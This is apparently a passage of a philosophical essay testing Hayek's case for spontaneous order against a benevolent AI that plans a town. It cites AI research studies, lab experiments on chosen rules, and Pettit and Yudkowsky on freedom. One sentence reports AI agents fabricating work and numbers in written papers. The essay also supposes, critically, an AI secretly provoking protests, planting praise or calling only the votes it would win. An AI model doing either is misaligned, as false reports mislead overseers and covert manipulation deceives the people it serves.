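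Hayek's account of planning therefore fits a planner that is short-sighted or whose overseers punish every failure. A patient planner would run experiments, and the town could build such a planner.

But the AI needs the figure of one in twenty before it can do this sum. It could estimate the chance for a new kind of bakery from other bakeries, but it would have to guess for something without a precedent, and different people would guess very differently. In a market, someone who guesses one in two can go ahead with his own money even if everyone else thinks the idea is foolish.

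The index is a more serious difficulty. Hayek thought that people discover ends as well as means by trial and error. In a free society a few individuals take up a new aim, which most people may later adopt. We cannot say now what another generation will find good or beautiful. Suppose some shopkeepers in the town start leaving their back rooms open at night for anyone who wants to play music, and twenty years later most residents think it is the best thing about living there. In the first years the AI would record noise complaints and lost sleep. The index includes reported satisfaction, so it would eventually register the benefit, but only if the custom survived long enough for people to learn to enjoy it.

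Hayek's account of how a society settles which ends are good is less attractive. He wrote that the decline of groups with the "wrong" beliefs would decide the matter. But a custom can spread because it helps a group recruit soldiers, and most people would want to judge it on other grounds. The more modest claim that people often find out what they value by living with it does not depend on this theory.

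Hayek accepted organizations and counted rivalry between them as competition. He feared a single agency with the exclusive right to try things and the power to stop others, granted on the assumption that it knew best. The town's AI has that right over the market street, because nobody can open a shop there unless it assigns them a unit. Hayek remarked that unfree societies learn from free ones. If other towns have no such AI, the town's AI could copy any soup shop that did well there, but an AI in charge of a whole civilization would have nobody to copy.

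### The robots that ignored the goal

Computer scientists have tested a related claim, that a search can find more without aiming at a fixed goal, because the steps leading to a good result often do not resemble it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them further in.

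Their main experiment evolved small neural networks, each of which steered a simulated robot through a maze for a fixed time. In one version, the program bred from the networks whose robots finished nearest the goal. In the other it ignored the goal and bred from those whose robots finished somewhere new. It scored novelty as

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

the average distance between a robot's final position x and the k nearest final positions μᵢ of other robots, including some from earlier generations.

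In a maze of medium difficulty, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-directed search about 56,000. The hard maze had dead ends that came close to the goal. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs, and breeding from networks at random solved it in 4. Goal-directed search solved it in only 3, because the robots crowded into the dead ends and breeding from the "best" of them kept them there.

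Then Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could wander into empty space. A robot could now do something new just by stopping at a different spot outside. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 runs out of 100, and goal-directed search solved it in 2. Novelty search had worked well before only because the walls kept most novel behaviour relevant to solving the maze.

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) extended the idea with a method that rewards behaviour for departing from what earlier trends predict. In its most difficult maze, surprise search succeeded in 67 of 100 runs, novelty search in 48 and goal-directed search in none. More recent systems have returned to using a goal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes two of them in its survey of earlier work. AlphaEvolve uses a language model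 to propose programs for an evolutionary search, and an automatic test scores them. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and it also keeps agents according to their scores.

An AI that raises the town's index every month may get stuck like the robots in the dead end. But the mazes are evidence only against a fixed goal, not against a single planner, since one program ran all of novelty search and two researchers decided what would count as new. The town's AI could use the same method if the council let it. It would then face the problem of the missing walls, because a shop can be different in endless ways and hardly any of them are worth having.

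### What the proofs of 2026 changed

A directed search can also find very new things. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its AI models, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is computationally intractable to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. Proofs in this field rely on codes, which are ways of writing information so that a quick test can catch errors. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years, found that the AI had invented a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones that specialists use.

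Some of the answers contradicted what specialists believed. The time needed to multiply two n by n tables of numbers grows roughly as a power of n, and many computer scientists were extremely confident that the lowest possible power was 2. In November, OpenAI's models proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected this result to be much easier to prove than the most famous open problem in computer science. The method that reaches 9/4, from the October release, took a completely different approach from earlier record-setting methods.

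Davidson's claim that AI only looks backward fails here too, and so does any defence of spontaneous order that rests on it.

The mathematical cases have two features that a market street lacks. First, the AI did not have to choose the target. The computer scientist Subhash Khot had stated the Unique Games Conjecture, and a scattered community of researchers had come to regard it as important without anyone directing them to. Second, a computer can check a proof. When Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, the result ran to 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Nobody will read all of that code, or needs to in order to know that the theorem is true.

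There was also competition. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, another central conjecture, on the same day. Anthropic's showed that certain circuits must have a size of at least about exp(log^(4/3) n), and OpenAI's gave the weaker bound exp(log^(5/4) n). According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three human researchers had also rushed out their own milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof of Unique Games. If a single agency had had the exclusive right to work on these problems, the world would have had only one bound for VP ≠ VNP, and it might have been the weaker one. Moshkovitz still suspects that Unique Games has a more natural proof using a different code, which a planner that only wanted the theorem would have no reason to look for.

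### Where no computer can check the answer

People disagree about whether this success extends to questions without checkable answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks a computer can verify and its performance on open-ended ones.

Some of their evidence comes from the study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers on AI, one paper per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. Each agent had dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed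 its approach after that. When reviewers criticized the design of the research, the agents mostly added caveats. This resembles Hayek's standstill on a small scale, since the agents retreated to what they could do safely even though more than half of their model budget was unspent.

Other tests in the autumn of 2026 had similar results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a new training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gains. In Welleck (2026), *Into the Unknown*, nine agents wrote 135 follow-ups to scientific papers. None met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its records. The evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests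 of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These results are a weak basis for a theory of society. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. Their graders had their own approach to the question and knew that an AI had written the answers. The study mainly used a model that newer ones have since surpassed. AI has also improved very fast at some work that no computer can check.

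*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) is more helpful because it separates good methods from good questions. The two political scientists had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, without knowing which were which. They preferred GPT-4's research design to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost every frontier model released from January 2026 onward beat him on design. The graders still mostly thought that we would learn more from Snyder's questions.

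In Hall and Myers's test, human graders showed no consistent agreement about which research questions were better. If that is typical, an AI has no single standard of a good question to learn, at least in the study of politics. Hall and Myers also mention an analysis which holds that models' research taste already exceeds that of human experts, but it covers AI research, a tidier field. A planner could train the AI on one person's taste or on the average of many, and would then get studies that suited that taste. If a thousand researchers chose for themselves, some would pursue questions that the average grader thinks are dull. A few of those questions might turn out to matter, and no one can pick them out beforehand.

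### Do different AIs have different ideas?

A search also finds less if all the searchers look in the same place. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) compared scientific papers that did and did not use AI. Scientists who used AI had more impact and advanced faster in their careers. But in every field studied, research that used AI covered a narrower range of topics, and the researchers who followed it up engaged less with one another. The study could not fully establish that AI caused these differences, since scientists who take up AI may, for instance, already work on popular topics.

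This narrowing came from scientists' separate choices, not from a planner. Each scientist had a good personal reason to use AI, and none intended the loss of variety. A funding agency could try to correct it by paying for work on neglected topics, so the case is a difficult example for people who trust dispersed control to produce variety.

Language models may add to the problem by giving similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers to each request from every model. It converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar these lists were, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and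 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures prove much less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues compared their pairs only with answers to unrelated requests, and any two answers to the same request will look similar by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20 to 32% of them still scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Neither study collected answers from people, so they don't show whether people's answers would be more varied.

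In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of answers about time used a river as the metaphor. Small shares used others, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and changing the wording of the request reliably produced more variety.

The model can therefore produce rare ideas, but someone has to ask for them. If the shopkeepers, once free of the planner, all ask one model what to stock and take its first suggestion, the street may fill up with similar shops. A planner that asked for a hundred different shops and tried out some of the odd ones could create a more varied street than they would.

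### Simulated streets

A defender of planning can go further and propose that the AI do all the trial and error itself. It could build thousands of simulated towns, fill them with simulated shoppers and shopkeepers, and let the soup shops fail there. The economics website Econlib quotes an endnote in which Hayek cites the scientist J. A. Wheeler: "Our whole problem is to make the mistakes as fast as possible." Simulated shopkeepers can make mistakes far faster than real ones, and no real shopkeeper loses his savings.

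Someone who writes the rules of a simulation does not usually know what they will produce. The groups of language models studied by Ashery and colleagues, for example, developed a preference for one letter that nobody had written into the rules. Hayek said in his lecture that an experiment on competition would be of little interest if the observer already knew all the facts that competition was supposed to discover, but this objection does not apply to most simulations.

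Hayek gave a better answer in his 1960 essay, where he wrote that an organization set up to increase knowledge will succeed only as far as the beliefs behind its design are true. If the simulated shoppers want what real shoppers wanted last year, they will turn down the Walkman, as the people in Sony's surveys did. For the simulation to be accurate, they must acquire new wants the way people do. The AI could check this by comparing its forecasts with real launches, and after five hundred correct forecasts it would be reasonable to trust the next one. But those five hundred launches would have to happen in real shops, and the AI would need a steady supply of new launches because the record would become a poorer guide as people's tastes changed.

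If the simulated people were as inventive and changeable as real ones, though, thousands of them would be pursuing their own aims with no one directing the result. The AI would have moved a spontaneous order, with its dispersed control, into a computer rather than replaced it. That would still be very valuable if it spared real people the failures, but less so if the simulated people could suffer from their own.

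Simulation would also work better for discovering means than ends. If a simulated baker finds a cheaper way to heat an oven, the real baker can use it tomorrow. But suppose the simulated residents grow to love music in the back rooms over twenty years. The real residents have not had those years, so the AI would be giving them noise at midnight because other people had come to like it. It could tell them what happened in the simulation and let them decide whether to try the music, but they would have to live with it for a while to find out whether they agreed.

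The AI could also experiment on real streets, by running a hundred under different rules and copying whatever worked. That is trial and error, and it may well be quicker than waiting for shopkeepers to imitate one another. But the AI would choose all hundred sets of rules and judge them all by one index, so someone with an idea that the AI expected to fail would have nowhere to try it.

The council could deal with that by reserving some shop units for people whose proposals the AI had turned down, and letting the AI learn from the results. These shops would fall outside the AI's plan, and most would probably fail. The AI could not calculate in advance how many units to set aside, because that depends on what the tenants would discover.

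## Goods that depend on not having been planned

Suppose the town's AI could also predict exactly how every new shop and custom would turn out before anyone tried it. Any remaining loss would come from the planning itself, since there would be nothing left to find out.

### States that vanish when you aim at them

People who try hard to fall asleep stay awake, and a host who is visibly trying to act natural does not seem natural. Elster (1983), in *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, studies states, such as spontaneity, that arise only as side effects of actions with another aim, because trying to produce them prevents them.

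Elster describes two mistakes about these essential by-products. Many of them are desirable, so people are tempted to produce them on purpose, and fail, which he calls the moral fallacy of by-products. The intellectual fallacy is the temptation to explain such a state as the result of somebody's effort to create it, although its existence suggests that nobody made the effort. This second fallacy resembles Ferguson's complaint about stories of great founders.

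An AI that set out to give the town a lively street might seem to be committing the moral fallacy. But Elster's core case is a person trying to bring about a state in himself, and a planner is somebody else. A father who cannot will himself to sleep can still read his daughter to sleep. For each good, then, we can ask whether an outsider could arrange it, and whether he could do so with the knowledge of the people who enjoy it. There are three possible answers:

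1. The good fails only when the person concerned aims at it, so a third party can arrange it openly.
2. A third party can arrange it, but only in secret.
3. The good consists partly of its own history, so nobody can arrange it. It is an origin-dependent good, which means that an exact copy with a different history would be worth less.

### Trust and street life: open arrangement

A man who sets out to win his neighbour's trust gives her a reason to wonder what he wants. But the AI could openly give the two of them adjoining market stalls. They would know why they were side by side, and they would still come to trust each other after a few returned favours, because the favours are good evidence of reliability no matter who assigned the stalls. The AI could also ruin this by helping too much, since nobody would need to learn who was reliable if it repaid every bad debt in town.

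The street life that Jane Jacobs described also depends on not having been planned. Jacobs thought that trust on a city street grows out of many small contacts, such as asking the grocer for advice or nodding to boys on a doorstep, and that nobody can institutionalize it. Paid watchers would put more eyes on the street, but hiring them would not give residents a deli owner they trust with their keys.

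But Jacobs also listed four conditions for a lively district, and a city can plan for all of them. The district needs more than one main purpose, short blocks, buildings of varying age, and enough residents. Only the old buildings are hard to plan for, and Jacobs valued them largely for their low rents, which an AI that sets rents can reproduce in new ones. People create street life while going out for other reasons, such as buying bread or beer, so a planner can aim for it without spoiling it. A planner with full knowledge and foresight would also understand such streets, unlike the planners Jacobs fought.

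### Slang and protest: secret arrangement

Slang marks who belongs to a group, so children would avoid new playground words if the AI published a list of them every month. The AI could instead teach a word to a few popular children, who would spread it like the planted agents in Ashery and colleagues' experiment. The other children would happily use the word as long as they thought it was theirs. It would sometimes survive even if they learned where it came from, since people knowingly pick up catchphrases from advertisements. But people usually adapt those phrases to a use of their own, which makes them theirs. Slang is therefore a borderline case between goods that depend on not having been planned and goods that a planner can arrange openly.

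A protest movement is a clearer case. Residents who march against a rent rise may gain self-respect and a habit of acting together, but they gain these by trying to get lower rents. An AI with foresight could raise the rents just enough to provoke a march and then give way. The anger and the friendships would be real, but if the marchers learned that the AI had raised the rents to improve their characters, they would feel used.

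The AI assumed here pursues its published aim honestly, so it can't make secret arrangements. Planning in this town therefore can't provide goods that depend on secrecy, just as it can't provide goods that depend on history. A less honest AI would do wider damage, because once residents learned that one protest had been staged, they would suspect the next real one, and the council could no longer treat a full square as a sign that people objected.

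### Reputation and folk music: no arrangement

The baker values, and his customers rely on, a deserved reputation, which means that people think well of him because of how he has treated them. The AI could make people speak well of him by secretly planting praise, but he would not have earned it. The AI can give him opportunities to be honest, but he earns the reputation only by taking them himself.

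Folk singers learn songs from one another and change them as they go. The AI could write a song that no scholar could tell from an old one, but generations of singers would not have shaped it. Someone who valued it as their work would have been misled.

A song that someone planned can still become a folk song. Many English folk songs began as ballads that writers produced for money and printers sold for pennies. Singers made them into folk songs by what they did with them afterwards. They could do the same with the AI's song if the AI left them alone for long enough, but not if it revised the song every month to please listeners.

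### Two towns

Cohen argued for keeping valuable things that already exist, and Sandel for accepting what we did not choose, but neither argument settles whether a perfect copy of a town that grew without a plan would be worth less than the original. Two imaginary towns, Oldbridge and Newbridge, match in every present detail, down to the worn step at the court door. Oldbridge grew over six centuries. An AI designed Newbridge last spring, including its bent lanes and worn step, and had machines build it.

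In an earlier article on by-products, Elster mentions a denim jacket whose label described any defect as "intentional and part of the design". He found the label repellent, and it would also describe much of Newbridge's charm.

If the towns really match in every detail, the people of Newbridge must also believe that their great-grandparents traded on the market street, and they are wrong. The argument that Oldbridge holds more value can then run as follows:

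1. In Oldbridge, the shopkeepers are proud of something that they and their predecessors did, and people who are grateful for the law of walls are grateful to judges who existed.
2. In Newbridge, people have the same pride and gratitude, but these rest on false beliefs.
3. It is better for such attitudes to fit the facts, even if nobody ever finds out.
4. So Oldbridge has something of value that Newbridge lacks.

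The AI's index would give the towns equal scores because their residents report equal satisfaction. The index counts pride only as a feeling, and residents of both towns feel it. If Newbridge lacks something, the index cannot detect it, and a more capable AI maximizing the same index would not detect it either.

People will disagree about step 3. Suppose one man has friends who love him, and another has friends who are paid actors and never give themselves away. Most people would rather be the first man, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Someone who thinks only experience matters can answer that we prefer the first life because we can't help imagining the day the second man finds out. The example does not refute that view, but it makes the view harder to accept.

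The argument is much weaker if the AI tells the truth. Newbridge's residents would then know that their town was a year old. They would have no false pride, and the towns would no longer match in every present detail. Newbridge would still lack a past, but so does every new town. Founding a town without a past wrongs no one, and the residents acquire one by living there. Much of what seems wrong with Newbridge is therefore that its people have been deceived.

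A further difficulty with using the example to favour unplanned order is that the value in step 1 depends on people having made the place, whether or not they planned it. Suppose the people of Oldbridge had planned their street at a public meeting in 1650 and built it themselves. Their descendants could be just as proud of it, and would have more reason for gratitude, because the founders would have intended the street they left behind.

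### Does it matter where a thing came from?

One objection is that a thing's origin doesn't affect its worth. A loaf feeds you equally well whether a baker or a machine made it, and a drug that cures a child is no worse because an AI found it. On this view, people who prefer Oldbridge have confused the usual signs of a good town, such as age, with what makes a town good.

The objection is right about bread, medicine and most of what a town provides, but it fails for things we value as links to particular people. A widower whose wedding ring was secretly replaced with a perfect copy has lost something, even if he never notices. An apology that somebody else wrote and sent in your brother's name is not an apology from your brother, whatever it says. A town's war memorial would likewise be pointless without a history, though its drains don't need one.

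The thought experiment also doesn't show how large the value is, because it holds everything else equal. If Newbridge's layout saved one child a year from being run over, hardly anyone would choose Oldbridge because its step is authentic. The difference in worth may be real but small enough for ordinary gains to outweigh it.

Defenders of Oldbridge often compare Newbridge to a forged painting. In 1937 a museum in Rotterdam acquired *The Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer. After the war, the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. Critics who had admired the picture stopped admiring it, although the picture had not changed. Some of that was snobbery, but they also had a good reason, because they had admired it as the achievement of a seventeenth-century painter and it was not one.

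The comparison with forgery supports less than it seems to. A forger lies about who painted the picture, but an honest copyist doesn't, and people hang honest copies without feeling cheated. We also value a painting largely as someone's achievement, but a town mainly as a place to live. And a town that the AI designed without imitating anything would be an original work. Visitors might admire it as they admire a cathedral and rightly credit the AI, though the residents could take no credit for it.

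### Letting the town grow

A defender of the AI can reply that if a real history is valuable, the AI can let one happen instead of forging one. It could lay out the drains, hand over the shops and leave the residents to make the rest of the town, mistakes included. Their pride in the street would then be as justified as anyone's in Oldbridge.

This reply works only if the AI stops revising the street and accepts results that it knows how to improve, since a street that it corrects each month is not one that the shopkeepers made. The outcome may not be really open if the AI foresees it, but the residents would at least have built the street themselves. The AI would be giving them the good by declining to plan that part of their lives.

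The AI would have no reason to hold back under its present index, unless people reported more satisfaction when allowed to build things than when given the better street. The council would have to instruct it to hold back.

### The same rule, chosen and imposed

So far the case for origins has rested on intuitions about imaginary towns. Experimental economists have tested a narrower question, whether the same rule works differently when the people under it chose it. In *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010), 276 Brown University students played a game in groups of four, meeting a random partner from the group in each round. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. A defector paired with a cooperator earned 60 and left the cooperator with 10. Defecting therefore earned more whatever the partner did, and by the tenth round only about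 7% cooperated.

The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the 60 points to 48. Under the fine, cooperating was the best reply to a cooperator, but only just. A player who cared only about points should cooperate if p, the chance that the partner would cooperate, satisfied

50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p),

which means that p had to exceed 30/32, or about 94%. The fine could work only if people were very confident in one another.

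After the vote, the computer randomly decided whether to count each group's votes. If it ignored them, it randomly imposed the fine or left it out, and it told the students what had happened. In the next round, 82% of those who had voted for the fine cooperated if their group had chosen it, compared with 58% if the computer had imposed it. Those who had voted against the fine cooperated about equally often either way (41% and 42%).

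Groups that choose a fine probably contain more cooperative people to begin with, so comparing whole groups would be misleading. Comparing people who cast the same vote removes that problem. The students might also have learned from a successful vote that their partners wanted to cooperate. To check this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran further sessions with 148 students and told some of those under an imposed fine that at least two members of their group had voted for it. Of the supporters who were told this, 62.5% cooperated, so the information accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in cooperation.

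All the students had voted, including those the computer overruled, so voting produced the effect only when the votes counted. If the town's AI consulted residents and then did what it had already decided, this experiment gives no reason to expect them to cooperate more.

### Where the effect fails

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, reanalysed the Brown data by a new method and estimated that choosing the fine raised cooperation by 13 percentage points across supporters and opponents together. Their next experiment suggests that the effect has limits. They asked 216 students at the University of York to add up sets of two-digit numbers for twenty minutes, for either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups voted on the payment scheme, and the computer chose for others. Under payment by results, students averaged about 45 correct answers when their group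 had chosen the scheme (adjusted for who had voted which way) and 41 when the computer had, a difference that chance could easily explain. Nobody's pay in this task depended on anyone else's effort, and Dal Bó and colleagues suspect that choosing a rule helps mainly when people have to guess what others will do.

*Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) lists about two dozen studies in which democratic choice helped cooperation, eleven with mixed or insignificant results, and a few in which it did harm, especially among outvoted minorities. In one Swiss experiment, a mild fine worked much better when people had voted for it. When other researchers repeated that experiment in China, people cooperated more under imposed rules. The effect also seems to be weaker in groups of ten than in groups of two or four, and hardly anything is known about large electorates. It would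 be rash to predict from these studies how twenty thousand townspeople would behave.

Taking part can also be a burden. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) had 76 groups of five play 25 rounds of a game. Each round, players received 10 units and decided how many to put into a pool, which the experimenters doubled. Some groups shared the pool equally. Others voted on whether to favour high contributors, favour low contributors or share equally. Average contributions were 3.88 units without voting and 6.99 with free voting. When a vote cost 3 units, contributions fell to 5.12, abstentions rose from 2.4% to 40%, and abstainers did better than the voters in their own group. The experiment does not isolate the effect of choosing, because the voting groups could also pick a better rule than equal sharing. But it suggests that many residents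 might leave the voting to their neighbours if the AI put every monthly revision to a vote.

### Self-government or spontaneity?

These results favour rules chosen by the people who live under them, but they aren't evidence for spontaneous order. The experimenters designed each rule, and the players adopted it by a deliberate collective decision. A town meeting that voted for an AI's draft law of walls would be doing much the same thing.

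*Inherited Institutions* (Langenbach and Tausch, 2017) comes closer to testing the effect of history alone. In a laboratory in Bonn, 300 people, mostly students, were put into groups of three. Each person had 20 points to keep or put into a common fund, which paid every member half a point for each point in it. In some groups a rule fined anyone who gave less than all 20, but the fine was only 4 points, and a player who kept all 20 gained 10 before the fine. The first set of groups either voted on this rule or had a random draw decide. A second set then inherited the first set's outcome and learned how it had been decided.

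In the first set, people gave an average of 14.33 points under a rule they had voted for and 10.05 under one the draw had imposed. Part of this gap exists because cooperative people are more likely to vote for fines. The gap almost disappeared among the heirs, who gave 10.94 points under a rule their predecessors had chosen and 10.45 under one the draw had imposed. Langenbach and Tausch conclude that the benefit depends on people taking part themselves.

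This result is a problem for admirers of the common law. None of the town's current residents chose the old law of walls, so on this evidence they would cooperate with it no better than with a rule the AI imposed. The evidence is thin, because the heirs had no tie to the strangers who voted before them, whereas a town's law comes with family stories and long habit. Still, the experiments give residents a reason to want a say in their rules, but none to prefer rules that nobody made.

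An AI with foresight would know all this and might hold votes only because they make people cooperate. Elster (1986) argues in *The Market and the Forum* that it is self-defeating to treat political participation as an end in itself because of what it does for citizens, since those benefits are by-products of settling something that matters. The AI's votes would have to settle something too, and residents might then reject a rule that would have helped them. In Bonn, groups that voted the fine down gave 4.03 points, compared with 8.10 in groups where the draw had ruled it out. An AI that could predict every result would be tempted to call only the votes it would win, and it could not tell the residents this.

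## Freedom under a planner that knows enough and means well

In the essay that FEE published in 1960, Hayek conceded that if people were omniscient and knew their future wants as well as their present ones, "there would be little case for liberty". Suppose the town's AI knows everything that bears on the residents' lives, including what they will come to want, and sincerely tries to help them. Hayek's argument then gives them little reason to ask it to leave their choices alone.

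His argument commits him to this because it treats freedom as a means of discovery. He thought that most of what a person gains from freedom comes from how other people use theirs, and that a freedom used by one person in a million may be worth more to society than one that everybody uses. Nobody can tell beforehand who that person will be, so society has to give the freedom to everyone. An omniscient planner could license only the shopkeeper whose music nights the town would come to love, and get the same discovery with less disturbance. Hayek himself wrote that if we knew how people would use their freedom, a majority could get the same results by deciding what each of them should do.

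He also thought individual liberty would make complete foresight impossible. That is a reason to doubt that such a planner could exist alongside free people, but it doesn't settle what they would lose if one did.

Hayek could have made a better argument from his own definition of liberty. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, the book the essay comes from, he defined liberty as independence from another person's arbitrary will, and remarked that a courtier living in luxury at his prince's command may be less free than a poor peasant. The courtier would be no freer if the prince could read his mind, because he would still be subject to the prince's will.

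### The benevolent master

The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib (2017), thinks Hayek badly overstated his case. He argues that without freedom we would still be subject to the government's force, even if everyone knew all our future wants and exactly how we would use that freedom. We would also have no reason to expect a government to provide what we want just because it knows what that is.

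Henderson's doubt about the government's motives does not apply to a planner that means well. His point about force still applies, but he doesn't explain what is wrong with force that only does people good. Foresight alone is harmless. A waiter who knows that you will order the fish has no power over you, but he would if he could decide what you ate, even if he couldn't predict your order.

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that freedom is non-domination, which means not being at another's mercy, however kind the other is. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) traces the idea to Rome, where a free person had legal security in a standard range of choices regardless of what others wished. A slave lacked that security no matter how much latitude the master allowed. A Prospect review of Pettit's *Just Freedom* gives his modern example, Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald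 has tremendous power over her but denies her nothing. Nora would be free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes, but Pettit thinks she plainly isn't.

He gives another argument that freedom requires more than the absence of interference. IEET's *Freedom* illustrates it with the wives in Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Women*, whom law and custom treated as their husbands' property. If freedom were only the absence of interference, a wife could make herself free by charming her husband until he never wanted to stop her. But having to charm someone in order to do as you like is a sign that you are not free.

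Although nobody can charm the town's AI, the baker is still in a position like Nora's, because he keeps his shop only as long as the monthly calculation favours him. The AI treats him well, but it can change any of the terms on which he holds the shop.

A defender of the AI can answer that Torvald might change his mind, whereas this planner never will. Part of our unease about Nora surely comes from the danger that her husband's kindness will end, and removing that danger reduces the unease but doesn't eliminate it. A grown woman whose wise father could veto any of her decisions would have reason to want the veto gone, even if he never used it wrongly.

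Pettit's standard may also be too strict. Any large enough group of neighbours could overpower any one of us by acting together, so by that standard nobody would ever be fully free. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, which helps answer this objection. Thousands of residents would have to find one another and agree before they could throw the baker out, while the AI can do it overnight.

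The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 challenge Pettit is answering, thinks the problem is instead being set beneath other people. If Kolodny is right, an AI with equal power over every resident might be less objectionable than a human ruler with the same powers, because it would not set any resident above another. The people who choose the AI's aim could still be the residents' superiors.

### The $250 gift

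In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on superintelligent AI, asks how something far cleverer than people could help them without taking over their lives. Human helpers always leave people some control over their own lives, since even devoted parents can't foresee everything their children might do. Yudkowsky feared that an AI might leave them none. People might stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do, because they trusted the AI to rescue them. Or its help might be so exact that their choices no longer affected how things turned out.

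Yudkowsky rejected the idea of dealing with lost effort by having the AI pretend it would let people fail, because we can care about really steering our lives, not just about believing that we do. He illustrated the loss of control with a sum of money.

An AI wants you to have at least a million dollars. It forecasts that you will make $999,750 if it leaves you alone, so it gives you $250 and does nothing else. You earned 99.975% of the total, but if the AI had forecast that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million, leaving you with the same total. Suppose a second AI gives you a million dollars whatever it expects you to earn. It has given you 4,000 times as much as the first, but every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer.

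| What you earn | Total if the AI tops you up to a million | Total if the AI gives everyone a million |
|---|---|---|
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Yudkowsky concluded that the larger gift interferes less. He thought that since the gift depends on a forecast of your effort, you should count it as varying with your effort. He imagined someone replying that once the AI has handed over $250 and left, you will have only $250 if you do no work, so the work does matter. This reply treats the gift as fixed. Yudkowsky compared the question to Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, an accurate predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to leave behind a second box holding a smaller sum. Yudkowsky would leave the second box. Someone who would take both, because the money is already in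 place, can reject his view of the $250 for the same reason.

The town can avoid that puzzle because its AI acts every month. If the baker slacks in March, the AI tops up his income with a larger payment in April. In the most ordinary sense, then, his effort makes no difference to his income.

A stranger case is an AI that gives you a flat million because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. Yudkowsky accepted that this AI would constrain you more than the merely generous one, although both do the same thing. It seems odd that the worth of a gift should depend on the giver's private reasoning. A reader's comment under the essay suggests the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. Only the AI with the exact target would have changed its gift, and a council could check that in the AI's published policy without examining its thoughts.

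The two AIs in the table are the ends of a scale. Suppose the AI guarantees an amount G and reduces its help by a fraction t of whatever a person earns, y. As long as some help remains, that person's total is

G + (1 − t)y.

Topping up means t = 1, and the flat gift means t = 0. At t = 0.4, people keep 60 cents of each extra dollar. Ordinary welfare systems also have to choose a point on this scale, and a low t has drawbacks. The flat gift is very expensive, and under it a person who is too ill to work ends up with about half as much as the hard worker in the table, whereas topping up gives them both the same amount.

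Yudkowsky's argument concerns the parts of life in which people want to do things themselves. He didn't want effort to decide everything. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wrote, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI found the cure.

### Rules that people can use

For those parts of life, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI give people a world with better rules and otherwise keep out. The rules would be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. People pray to gods because they hope for an exception, but they know gravity has none, so instead of praying to it they have learned to build aeroplanes that fly.

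He came to this idea through the law. He had assumed that courts follow precedent out of respect for the past, which he thought was foolish because later judges know more. Then he learned the usual rationale, that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they can tell how a court will rule on them. If a judge improved the law on walls in every case, someone deciding where to build a wall couldn't tell which rule would apply.

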